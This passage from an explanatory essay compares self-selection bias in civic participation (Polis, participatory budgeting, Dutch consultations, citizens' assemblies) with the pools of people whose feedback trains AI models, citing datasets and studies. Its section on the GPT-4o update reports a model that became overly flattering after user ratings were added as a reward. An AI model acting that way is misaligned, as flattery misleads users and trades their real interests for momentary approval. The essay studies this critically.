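Weights can magnify such errors, especially when fake participants claim to belong to an underrepresented group. Suppose that 50 of the 400 non-graduates in the example were automated accounts, or people rushing through for a payment, and that all 50 answered yes. Fifty real non-graduates would have given 20 yes votes, so there are 30 too many. The unweighted result rises by three points, from 64% to 67%. But each false answer has a weight of 1.75, so the weighted result rises by 5.25 points, from 52% to about 57%.

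Organisers can ask for some effort before letting people in. For one event in Taiwan, only people who submitted a news report imagining life with AI in 2040 were invited to the Polis conversation. Audrey Tang told OpenAI's staff, in a conversation published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs, that most entrants would probably use generative AI to write their reports. A requirement like this also discourages people with little time, so it may keep out some fakes while increasing self-selection.

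### Why civic processes seldom use weights

In a binding budget vote, the weights in the example would make a non-graduate's ballot count 3.5 times as much as a graduate's. The city would have to record every voter's education, and graduates would have a reason to lie about theirs. Many voters would see unequal ballots as a violation of one person, one vote. A city could instead publish a weighted tally for information only, using a voluntary survey like the one New York gave its budget voters, but nonresponse to the survey would affect the tally.

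Citizens' assemblies correct the skew earlier, when they choose the panel. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* describes its 1/q selection as a form of reweighting in which a person's weight becomes their chance of getting a seat. Each member then has one vote. Weighting votes afterwards would be a poor substitute, because a panel of 40 with the same mix as the example would have an effective size of only 29, and extra weight for a non-graduate's vote could not supply the arguments that absent non-graduates would have made. Discussion is the purpose of an assembly, and *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* argues that poll results, even from good samples, differ from what the public would think after deliberating.

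Organisers of an open Polis conversation often have no demographic data to weight by. Weighting matters less when they look for common ground, because a group's size barely affects the result, but it would matter for any percentage they quote from the whole conversation.

### A Polis conversation with weights

In 2020, Demos ran a Polis conversation in Britain about how political campaigns use personal data. *Polis & the Political Process* (Smith, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) describes how a survey company recruited paid participants to match the population on age, region, gender and social class. Participants answered demographic questions before entering Polis, so the researchers could link their Polis votes to their traits. The researchers then weighted 997 people on eight traits, including education, income and past votes.

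The recruitment targets had worked for the traits they covered. Weighting only changed the number of women from 505 to 500. But 403 participants had degrees, and weighting cut them to the equivalent of 270. Recruiting by social class had not balanced education, much as Gill and Lord found with deprived areas and education in Britain.

Weighting changed the main result only slightly. The group most in favour of regulation made up 41% of the sample (404 people), and its published share, which appears to be weighted, was 38%. The shares of the other two groups moved by about a point. Recruitment probably made more difference than weighting. Nearly a third of participants agreed that they had no strong views on the subject, and an open link would probably have attracted fewer such people. Demos did not run an open conversation for comparison, so nobody can measure the difference.

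The conversation also had problems that weights for the whole sample could not fix. The company recruited younger people first, so they were less likely to vote on statements that others submitted later. Moderators accepted 3.6 statements per 100 middle-class participants and 1.9 per 100 working-class ones, although the two groups submitted constructive statements at almost the same rate. This difference may be chance, since it is only about 20 statements against nine, but weighting votes can't restore a statement that never appeared. Moderators removed gibberish and irrelevant statements, which made up just over half of all submissions, but nobody filtered out insincere votes.

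### Open consultations beside paid panels

The best evidence on what an open process misses comes from the Netherlands, where researchers have run several consultations in two versions at once. In both, participants saw a set of policy options and their effects, and advised the government on what to do. One version was open to anyone and could bring in new ideas. The other used paid participants from an internet panel and was meant to include people with weaker opinions.

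| Consultation | What participants supported | Paid panel | Open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing the lockdown, 2020 | Extra pressure on health care | 28% | 32% |
| Energy, 2023 | Share of points for fighting climate change | 9.0% | 17.3% |
| Energy, 2023 | Share of points for keeping costs low | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Climate, 2023 | Level of effort on wind power in the North Sea | 73.0% | 85.1% |
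| Climate, 2023 | Level of effort on imported biomass | 34.7% | 15.5% |
| Climate, 2023 | Level of effort on small nuclear plants | 46.0% | 46.1% |

The lockdown consultation had 26,293 open participants and 3,358 from the panel. Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, report that both groups most often recommended reopening "contact professions". They disagreed about hospitality and entertainment, which 20% of the panel recommended reopening and 45% opposed reopening, while supporters outnumbered opponents in the open version. A minister who saw only the open results would have been wrong about which side was larger. The researchers pooled the two groups in their main statistical model, so open participants supplied 89% of its data. They also published separate estimates for each group.

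The energy consultation drew 4,699 open participants and 3,197 from the panel, each of whom divided 30 points among ten goals. Mouter, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *Resultaten van de Landelijke Energieraadpleging 2023*, show that fighting climate change ranked first in the open version but sixth in the panel, while keeping costs low ranked last in the open version and third in the panel. They attribute this to the many open participants who had more than enough money each month. Weighting open participants on their finances would close the gap if money were its only cause, but part of the gap would remain within each income group if people also joined because they cared about the climate.

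*Burgerkeuzes in kaart* (de Vries, Mouter and colleagues, 2023) compares 8,733 open participants in the climate consultation with 2,849 from the panel. Participants moved a slider from 0% to 100% to show how much effort the government should put into each of ten energy sources. The two groups ranked the same three sources highest and the same two lowest. The report concludes that they gave roughly the same advice, with a real difference only on Dutch biomass, but its figures show larger gaps on imported biomass (19 points) and on continued use of natural gas with underground storage of emissions (17 points). The ranking was therefore more reliable than the level of support for each source.

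Open participants' average scores ran from 15.5% to 87.9%, while the panel's ran only from 34.7% to 76.4%. This may be because people who join without payment hold stronger views. But some paid participants may also have left sliders near the middle to finish quickly, since setting every option to about 50% produced enough energy to meet the target. If so, the panel would understate how strongly the public feels.

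The panels are imperfect benchmarks because all their members had chosen to join an internet panel, although the 2020 panel aimed to match the population on age and gender, and the 2023 panels on education as well. A large gap between the two versions is good evidence that self-selection affected the answers, but close agreement is weaker evidence that it didn't, because both versions may have missed the same people.

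## Whose feedback trains AI models?

AI developers draw on the same two sources as the Dutch researchers, people who respond to an open invitation and people paid to answer. They also hire workers to judge a model's answers, and use these judgements to train the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Hired workers first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The workers then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then scored new answers, and OpenAI adjusted InstructGPT to produce more answers like those that scored well.

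People enter a feedback pool in four main ways. Each has something like a turnout, but outsiders can seldom calculate it.

| Feedback pool | How people enter | Nearest thing to a participation rate | Who could know the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Apply for paid work and pass a test | Share of applicants hired | The laboratory or its supplier |
| Crowdworkers | Pick a task on a website for paid work | Share of eligible workers who take the task | The website |
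| Users who rate answers | Click a button or vote on a comparison | Share of answers, or of users, with a rating | The company that runs the product |
| Public-input samples | Accept a survey company's invitation | Share of those invited who finish | The survey company |

### Contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Applicants selected themselves, as volunteers for a citizens' assembly do, but OpenAI then chose among them with a screening test. The test measured how often each applicant agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts might upset people and how to rank answers to a set of prompts. The researchers also graded the answers that applicants wrote to delicate prompts. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of six out of seven.

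Unlike an assembly's quotas, OpenAI's test made the people selected more like its own researchers, at least in what they found offensive and which answers they preferred. Some of this filtering is harmless, since an applicant who ranks a wrong answer above a right one is a poor judge whatever their opinions. But the test also made it harder for people with a different sense of what is offensive to get in. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive content aimed at many groups. For legal reasons it couldn't hire by demographic traits, so it asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

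Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. About three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. Fewer than half of the team answered, so the share of graduates in a team of 40 could have been anywhere from 43% to 95%.

Two years earlier, in an optional survey for another OpenAI project, the people who judged summaries of texts were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The make-up of a contractor pool can therefore change quickly depending on where a laboratory recruits.

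OpenAI also hired a second group through the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and both groups preferred the same models. The test may therefore have made little difference. But both groups were people who look for work through the same two suppliers, so comparing them couldn't reveal a skew they shared.

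Contractors work to written instructions, which limits how much their own opinions count. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the bias formula, y is therefore a person's judgement under the developer's rules, so changing the rules could matter as much as changing the contractors. Customers also influenced the feedback by writing about 80% of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. OpenAI took no more than about 200 prompts from any one organisation. About 96% of its data was in English.

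The account of InstructGPT is unusually detailed, but OpenAI did not publish how many people applied, so outsiders cannot work out what share passed the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that OpenAI had disclosed few details of how it collected feedback, and that the public details covered the initial stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a later model, GPT-4o, with ideal answers "written by humans or existing models" and ratings from a variety of sources. OpenAI did not state who those humans were, or how many answers came from models.

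### Crowdworkers

Researchers who build datasets for others to use often publish more about the people whose feedback they collect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three datasets that record which of several answers a person preferred. HH ("helpful and harmless") comes from Anthropic, PRISM from a team led from the University of Oxford, and Community Alignment from Zhang and Milli's own team at Meta.

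| Dataset | People who gave judgements | Comparisons | Average per person | Comparisons not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

The HH data don't link comparisons to the people who made them, so researchers can't check whether a few of the 115 people made most of the comparisons.

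Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. They paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants had to be fluent in English and use a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who had only a phone. They talked with AI models on subjects of their choice and scored the answers.

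Prolific's active workers live mostly in Europe and North America, so the researchers set up separate studies in 33 countries, with quotas that gave each region a similar number of places. They also recruited samples in Britain and the United States that were meant to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the result still skews White, Western and educated. The quotas also didn't determine who filled the places within each region. Israelis made up 94% of the Middle Eastern participants, and everyone from North America outside the United States was Canadian. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM for tilting towards Western countries and lacking diversity in values.

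Crowdworkers see a task's description and pay before deciding whether to take it, so the work probably attracts people who are curious about AI as well as people who need the money. In PRISM, 28% of participants were very familiar with AI language models, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all. Even if Prolific published the share of its eligible workers who took the task, the figure would leave out everyone who had never joined the site.

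For Community Alignment, a data-labelling platform hired people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Zhang and colleagues balanced a subset of 2,215 people on age, gender and ethnicity, but deliberately do not call it representative. They use that word for a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, whom the polling company YouGov recruited and matched on education and region too.

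### Users who rate answers

Many AI products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. The company can count every answer it gives, so it can calculate exactly what share users rate. In the few published figures, that share is very small. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of use of Cider Chat, an AI assistant for software developers. The 372 users rated about 200 of some 36,000 answers, or 0.6%. The ratings came from about 120 of 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Each conversation belonged to one user, so at most about 120 users gave a rating, and at least two-thirds never did. In a research tool for scientists, users rated fewer than 2% of the reports it produced, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). Both tools serve specialists, so the rates for general chatbots could differ.

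Users who rate a chatbot's answers may be unusually pleased or annoyed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's model Claude, warns that they may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations. This can distort the average rating. Suppose that a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 delight the user, 7,000 are adequate and 1,000 annoy. If users rate 3% of the delightful answers, 0.2% of the adequate ones and 4% of the annoying ones, the company receives 60, 14 and 40 ratings respectively. Adequate answers are 70% of the total but only 12% of those rated. Even if everyone who rates an adequate answer clicks thumbs-up, only 65% of ratings are positive, although 90% of answers were satisfactory.

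A product's design also affects who rates it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 AI products and features that asked for feedback. They found that the buttons were often hard to find and the wording unclear, which probably leaves the rating to experienced or determined users. They also summarise an analysis of survey results on ChatGPT, whose feedback design encouraged quick comments on performance and discouraged discussion among users.

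Frik and colleagues nevertheless describe user feedback as potentially more representative than feedback from trained workers. Users ask their own questions, whereas a contractor has to guess what somebody else wanted. But at feedback rates like Cider Chat's, the ratings may still be a poor guide to what most users think of the answers.

These clicks can affect training. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering, and the ratings probably contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company also uses such ratings to train its models in general. OpenAI's longer account of the episode does not report how many users had clicked or give any information about them.

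Some researchers infer satisfaction from what people write next instead of relying on feedback buttons. This let *Reading Between the Lines* assess about 67% of conversations in Cider Chat instead of 2%. In the remaining third, the user sent only one message and may have left because the answer was perfect or because it was useless. *WildReward* (2026) sorted replies from real chats into five levels of satisfaction, discarded those that remained ambiguous, and used about 186,000 examples to train a reward model. Inferring satisfaction includes people who would never click a button, but it still favours users who make their feelings clear.

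### Voters on comparison sites

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied the site's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024 in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The log includes the language of each prompt but not the voter's age, sex or education. It identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, so a person who votes at home and at work may appear as two voters, and colleagues who share a connection may appear as one.

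The judgements of such a pool can change even if its members stay the same. Chen and colleagues found that in 14 pairs of unchanged models that voters compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived in 2024 were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, though, the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. This drift probably affects ratings of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, more than choices between two answers.

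Figures on votes per person don't always show whether a few people dominate. On 3D Arena, a similar site for models that generate 3D objects, 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes. *3D Arena* (2025) reports that only 3.7% of users voted more than 50 times and concludes that engagement was broad. But the published figures are consistent with those users casting anywhere from about 12% to about 65% of all votes.

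The French government runs a site of this kind, compar:IA, to collect preferences in French. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through educational and institutional networks reinforced the skew. Visitors to such sites also tend to write short prompts to test the models, so their preferences may not apply to everyday use.

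Votes on a site that compares AI models can be used to train the models as well as to rank them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that companies whose models appear on Chatbot Arena often receive data from it. In an experiment, adding more of this data to a model's training made it win more often on a test that closely tracks the site's results.

### People asked to help set the rules

Developers sometimes ask members of the public how a model should behave in general. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 American adults for Anthropic's project to draft rules for a model. The sample was meant to match the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the researchers depended on the company's records, so they couldn't include some other traits, such as race.

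They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI in the news nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor answers despite attempts to explain the subject. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% are a large group to exclude, if most of them would also have failed the screening, and the excluded people may well want different things from AI. The final sample matched all adults on four traits but contained only people who knew something about AI, so it represented neither all adults nor exactly the people who use AI.

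Researchers don't always need to exclude people who don't know the subject. Every participant in PRISM got a short introduction to language models, and one in ten had not been familiar with them before. But these participants were Prolific workers, who are used to online tasks, so the same approach might not have worked with Anthropic's sample.

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on sensitive subjects, then compared their rankings with the Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third were in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) lists the countries and publishes summary statistics on the participants' backgrounds. Participants had to be able to read English, although they could explain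 their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that this rule and its other criteria introduced selection bias.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs public consultations on AI, also recruits internationally. CIP's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform, with demographic data collected through Prolific. CIP has described one round as a "stratified representative sample" of 1,000 people from around 70 countries. That averages about 14 people per country, too few to represent any one country on more than a trait or two. CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that an earlier exercise with OpenAI, in June 2023, involved 1,000 "demographically representative Americans".

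PRISM and the Global Dialogues both recruited participants through Prolific, so their samples may be skewed in the same way, as may those of the two versions of the Dutch consultations. A survey company could publish the share of invited panel members who took part, but it couldn't calculate what share of the population would have joined its panel if asked.

### When AI models write the feedback

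Even in training that relies on human feedback, a model scores most of the answers. People ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, but the reward model then scored answers in 256,000 rounds of training. In one test, OpenAI split its contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted the choices of the fifth group 69.6% of the time, and those of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time. The reward model therefore imitated the judgments of about 40 people fairly well, and OpenAI could use it as often as it liked without asking anyone else.

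Developers can also have a general-purpose model judge answers instead of people. In Anthropic's version, called Constitutional AI, a model compares answers using written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In the project with 1,002 Americans, the principles came from the public's statements, but a model judged which answers best fit them. Anthropic also trained the resulting model on existing feedback about helpfulness from other people, so the public sample shaped only part of the training.

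An AI judge learns its standards from its training text and from the people who trained it. Self-selection among those people can therefore affect a model trained on the judge's feedback, even though no person takes part at that stage. For its 2025 survey, OpenAI built an AI ranker that applied the Model Spec to the same answers that participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time, which OpenAI took as evidence that people largely shared its rules. But OpenAI also states that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranker applied the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore show only that participants had similar tastes to the people whose preferences were used in that training.

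The judge can also come from another company. WildReward used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, to decide whether users had complained unfairly when a chatbot was right to refuse a request. For about 572 of the 186,000 labels, the model's judgment of a proper refusal replaced the user's. Zhang and colleagues at Meta used OpenAI's GPT-4o, instead of the original participants' choices, to pick the preferred answers in experiments with PRISM's prompts. It was right on 78% to 86% of the comparisons that the researchers had labelled by hand. This was reasonable for testing whether a model could learn a given set of values, but a developer who trained a product this way would rely on a competitor's feedback pool, about which little is public.

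Collecting more judgements from an AI judge reduces the margin of error but not the bias, the same problem Meng described in large surveys. Suppose a judge learned from contractors who preferred formal answers 70% of the time, while the new model's users are evenly split. If it copied the contractors accurately, it would favour formal answers in about 700,000 of a million comparisons, a 20-point bias. The new model's developer would have no ratings from its own users to reveal the bias, and might not know who the contractors were.

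Models also write most of the answers that people choose between. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models from different developers and found that their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. The answers matched only 41% of the preferences in the YouGov survey. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model reflected traditional values or an emphasis on security. Someone who wanted such an answer could not have chosen it, however carefully the researchers had recruited participants. The lean could come from the models' training text or from the people who rated them. The survey can't show which, and nobody else could tell unless developers disclosed far more about their raters.

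## Is the problem worse for AI feedback than for civic processes?

AI feedback is harder for outsiders to check than most civic processes. It is less clear whether its pools are also more skewed, partly because companies seldom publish the figures needed to find out. The table compares three civic processes with three kinds of feedback pool and gives the usual case for each.

| Process | Defined population | Number eligible or invited | Demographics | Quotas or weights | Public account of the result |
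|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory budgeting | Residents, sometimes above a set age | Easy to estimate | Voluntary surveys in some cities | Almost never | Vote totals and winning projects |
| Open Polis conversation | Often loose | Unknown | Rarely collected | Rarely | Statements, votes and groups |
| Citizens' assembly | People on a register or address list | Usually published | Collected from all volunteers | Quotas | Published recommendations |
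| AI contractors | Undefined | Known only to the company or its supplier | Rarely published | A screening test | None |
| Users who rate answers | The product's users | Known only to the company | Rarely published | None published | None |
| Public-input samples for AI | Adults in one or more countries | Known only to the survey company | Published in summary | Usually quotas | Published answers, sometimes with the company's response |

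The best-documented AI samples are easier to check than some civic processes. Bowling Green stored no demographic data on its 7,890 participants, whereas OpenAI published summary statistics on the roughly 1,000 people it surveyed in 2025, along with their answers. OpenAI also reported adopting some of the changes it drew from those answers, deferring others and rejecting the rest. It did not check with the participants that its proposals matched what they meant. For the 2023 exercise with CIP, OpenAI agreed only to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the findings. Most citizens' assemblies can also only make recommendations, but they advise governments, which voters can remove.

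### Reasons to think it is worse

AI feedback affects far more people than a civic process does. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors for InstructGPT was the same size as the median assembly in the OECD's database. An assembly of 40 usually advises one government, whereas InstructGPT's successor, ChatGPT, has users around the world.

A company may also train one reward model and use it to shape the answers that every user gets. A modest skew in who gives feedback can then give most users the opposite of what they want. Suppose 45% of users prefer formal answers and 55% prefer casual ones, and people who like formal answers are 1.5 times as likely to be in the feedback pool. They then make up 55% of the pool. If training pushed the model all the way towards the higher-scoring style, every user would get formal answers. Skew can do less harm in a participatory budget because it funds several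 projects, so a group that loses on one may win on another.

Whichever model a developer picked, a large share of people would prefer another, even if the pool of participants were balanced. In PRISM, the dataset of conversations with 21 models, Kirk and colleagues found that the model Americans chose most often came top in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared, usually against three others.

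### Reasons to think it is not

Contractors and crowdworkers mostly sign up for the money, so the link between taking part and opinion in the bias formula should be weaker for them than for civic participants. Budget voters turn out for a favourite project, and very few people unconcerned about climate change volunteered for Climate Assembly UK. A freelancer who ranks summaries of emails has no comparable stake in the result. This argument doesn't apply to users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, often because an answer pleased or annoyed them.

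In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for this kind of training, written guidelines also limit how far raters can apply their own views. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". It calls this the extension model, because the raters apply the researchers' judgement on a larger scale. On this view, it doesn't matter that the raters differ from the public, since OpenAI was not trying to poll the public. But the guidelines then reflect the views of the people who wrote them, almost certainly a smaller and less typical group than the raters.

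For many tasks, such as checking whether a summary gets its facts right, nearly everyone accepts the same answer. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on disagreement among raters, reports that demographic traits do not consistently explain differences between raters on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are. A pool of mostly young graduates might therefore give much the same answers on these tasks as anyone else would.

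New samples of feedback are also cheap. Paying PRISM's 1,500 participants cost roughly £16,000 before the recruitment website's fees, and data collection took a month. Austria's Good Council paid its 50 members about €360,000. A company that found a skew in its feedback could recruit a second pool and compare the two, but a city can hardly rerun a budget vote.

### How much do raters' backgrounds matter?

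A demographic skew in the pool matters only if people from different groups judge answers differently. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five answers on five-point scales. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants did. People aged 51 to 60 found the answers about 41% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did.

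These percentages sound larger than they are, because they come from a type of regression that usually measures changes in odds. If that is the case here, an 18% reduction would turn a 50% chance of a higher toxicity rating into about 45%, and a 44% increase would turn 50% into 59%. The material was also unusually contentious. All the prompts concerned gender, and the researchers chose the model that answered them because it had no safety filter.

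People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. A rater's sex or politics therefore only weakly predicts how they will judge a particular answer.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested how much people's demographic traits help predict their judgements. They gathered 147,297 judgements by 2,614 people of whether texts were offensive, polite, intimate, safe, or positive in tone, then trained a language model to predict each person's judgements with or without their age, gender, race and education. For people whose other judgements were in the training data, these traits improved the predictions, but an identification number for each person improved them much more.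 For people not in the training data, adding the traits made almost no difference. The earlier improvement came mainly from people with unusual combinations of traits, which had worked like identification numbers.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reached a similar result with a different method. They analysed four datasets of ratings of harmful language, allowing for the fact that some raters are harsher than others and some texts worse than others. In two of the datasets, no single trait of the raters had a reliable effect, but some combinations of traits did. In one dataset, older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Maurer and colleagues also split the raters of a third dataset into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects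 appeared in both, so two pools with matching demographics would not necessarily rate in the same way.

How closely raters' demographics are related to their ratings depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that race was strongly related to ratings of politeness, and age to ratings of toxicity. Demographic traits were only weakly related to ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were safe, even though raters disagreed more about safety than about politeness.

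Feedback also varies with where participants live. In PRISM, one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Participants chose their own topics, which may explain some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues showed representative samples in five countries the same prompts and answers, and found that people's values varied widely within every country.

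Because demographics are only weakly linked to ratings, a pool with too many graduates or young men need not produce badly skewed judgements. But balancing a pool on demographics would also do little to correct a skew in opinion. Civic organisers face the same limit when volunteers differ from their neighbours in ways that no quota covers. Balancing on age or education also would not undo the effect of OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT.

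### Does a different pool produce a different model?

Ali and colleagues next trained copies of seven models on the ratings of one group at a time, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score the copies' answers. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points out of 100 higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Copies trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.6 points on the same measure. Copies trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than copies trained on men's. The make-up of the pool therefore affected the models, but some technical choices affected them more.

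| Change in how the model learned | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 3.5 points |
| Five-point scale instead of a two-way choice | 4.4 points |
| Every rating kept instead of the majority's view | 8.4 points |

Like the change in the last row, the choice of counting rule in participatory budgeting can alter the result even when the same people vote. The models trained on women's or liberals' ratings are not necessarily better. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied the same standard to every model, and conservatives might have scored the answers differently.

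*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on political skew. The researchers trained two copies of each of three models, one on feedback from a simulated audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on the reverse. They based the simulated audiences on Democrats' and Republicans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys. They then asked both copies 160 other survey questions on which the parties differ sharply. The copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for the most affected model, 21% for the second and 12% for the third. In all five runs with each model, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were more popular with Democrats on average.

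Some of these differences would have arisen by chance, because two copies trained on the same feedback do not turn out identical. A side experiment with a smaller model suggests how many. Its two copies gave different answers to 3.8% of the questions when both received feedback from the whole survey population, compared with 31.9% when their audiences were separate. With gentler training, the figures for two of the main models fell to between 3% and 4%, about the same as the 3.8% in the side experiment.

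Collecting feedback from 50 simulated users per question instead of 10 didn't help. The share of questions on which the small model's copies disagreed rose from 20.6% to 32.9%, as one would expect from Meng's argument about large samples.

Törnberg and colleagues present the 90–10 split as a stress test, not an estimate of any company's current audience. They cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers. If companies train on their own users' ratings, each model could drift towards its audience and attract more of the same people. In a simulation of this loop, the gaps between models widened, but nobody has shown this happening in the market. Civic processes have no close equivalent, since a resident who dislikes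 Warsaw's budget vote can't take part in another city's instead.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings making a model worse is the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, but it also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations.

According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

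Neither account shows that self-selection was the cause. Users who click to rate answers may like flattery more than other users do, or most people may like it in the moment, in which case a representative group of raters would have rewarded it too. Deciding between these explanations would take data on what users who never rate answers thought of the same responses, and OpenAI has published none.

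The limited evidence leans towards the second explanation. Before release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared results with the old one. It looked at thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how people used the product. Usage data also covers people who never give feedback. OpenAI reported that the users in the test seemed to like the model, although it did not say which measures showed this. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

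If that reading is right, the main problem was what the ratings measured. A click records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, which may not mean the answer helped them. Better recruitment of raters would not fix that. OpenAI could easily test for self-selection by asking a random sample of users to rate their last answer and comparing the results with the voluntary clicks, much as Dutch researchers ran a paid panel alongside an open consultation.

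### Census-matched samples and lotteries

Kirk and colleagues applied the methods of citizens' assemblies to feedback pools by simulating small groups choosing a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups from PRISM's census-matched American sample, took the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited other people. Groups of 100 made better choices than groups of 10. Groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of the same size, and choices made by any single demographic group tended to suit outsiders less.

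Groups of 100 White people seemed to make better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse choices for people who were not White. An average over the whole population hides such a loss because it mostly reflects the majority. Polis's group-informed consensus is designed to avoid this.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, ran an assembly-style lottery on PRISM's raters. They set quotas on seven traits, including education, religion and age, to match American adults, and used the LEXIMIN algorithm to draw a panel from 1,394 people. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. They trained one copy of a model on the panel's judgements alone, a second on everyone's judgements weighted by each person's chance of being drawn, and a third on everyone's judgements without weights.

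To compare the copies, the researchers generated 3,000 questions from the 75 rules that Americans had helped to write for *Collective Constitutional AI*. They had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, rank the copies' answers by how well they followed the rules. The copy trained on the panel beat the unweighted copy 61.8% of the time, while the weighted copy beat the unweighted copy only 52.0% of the time.

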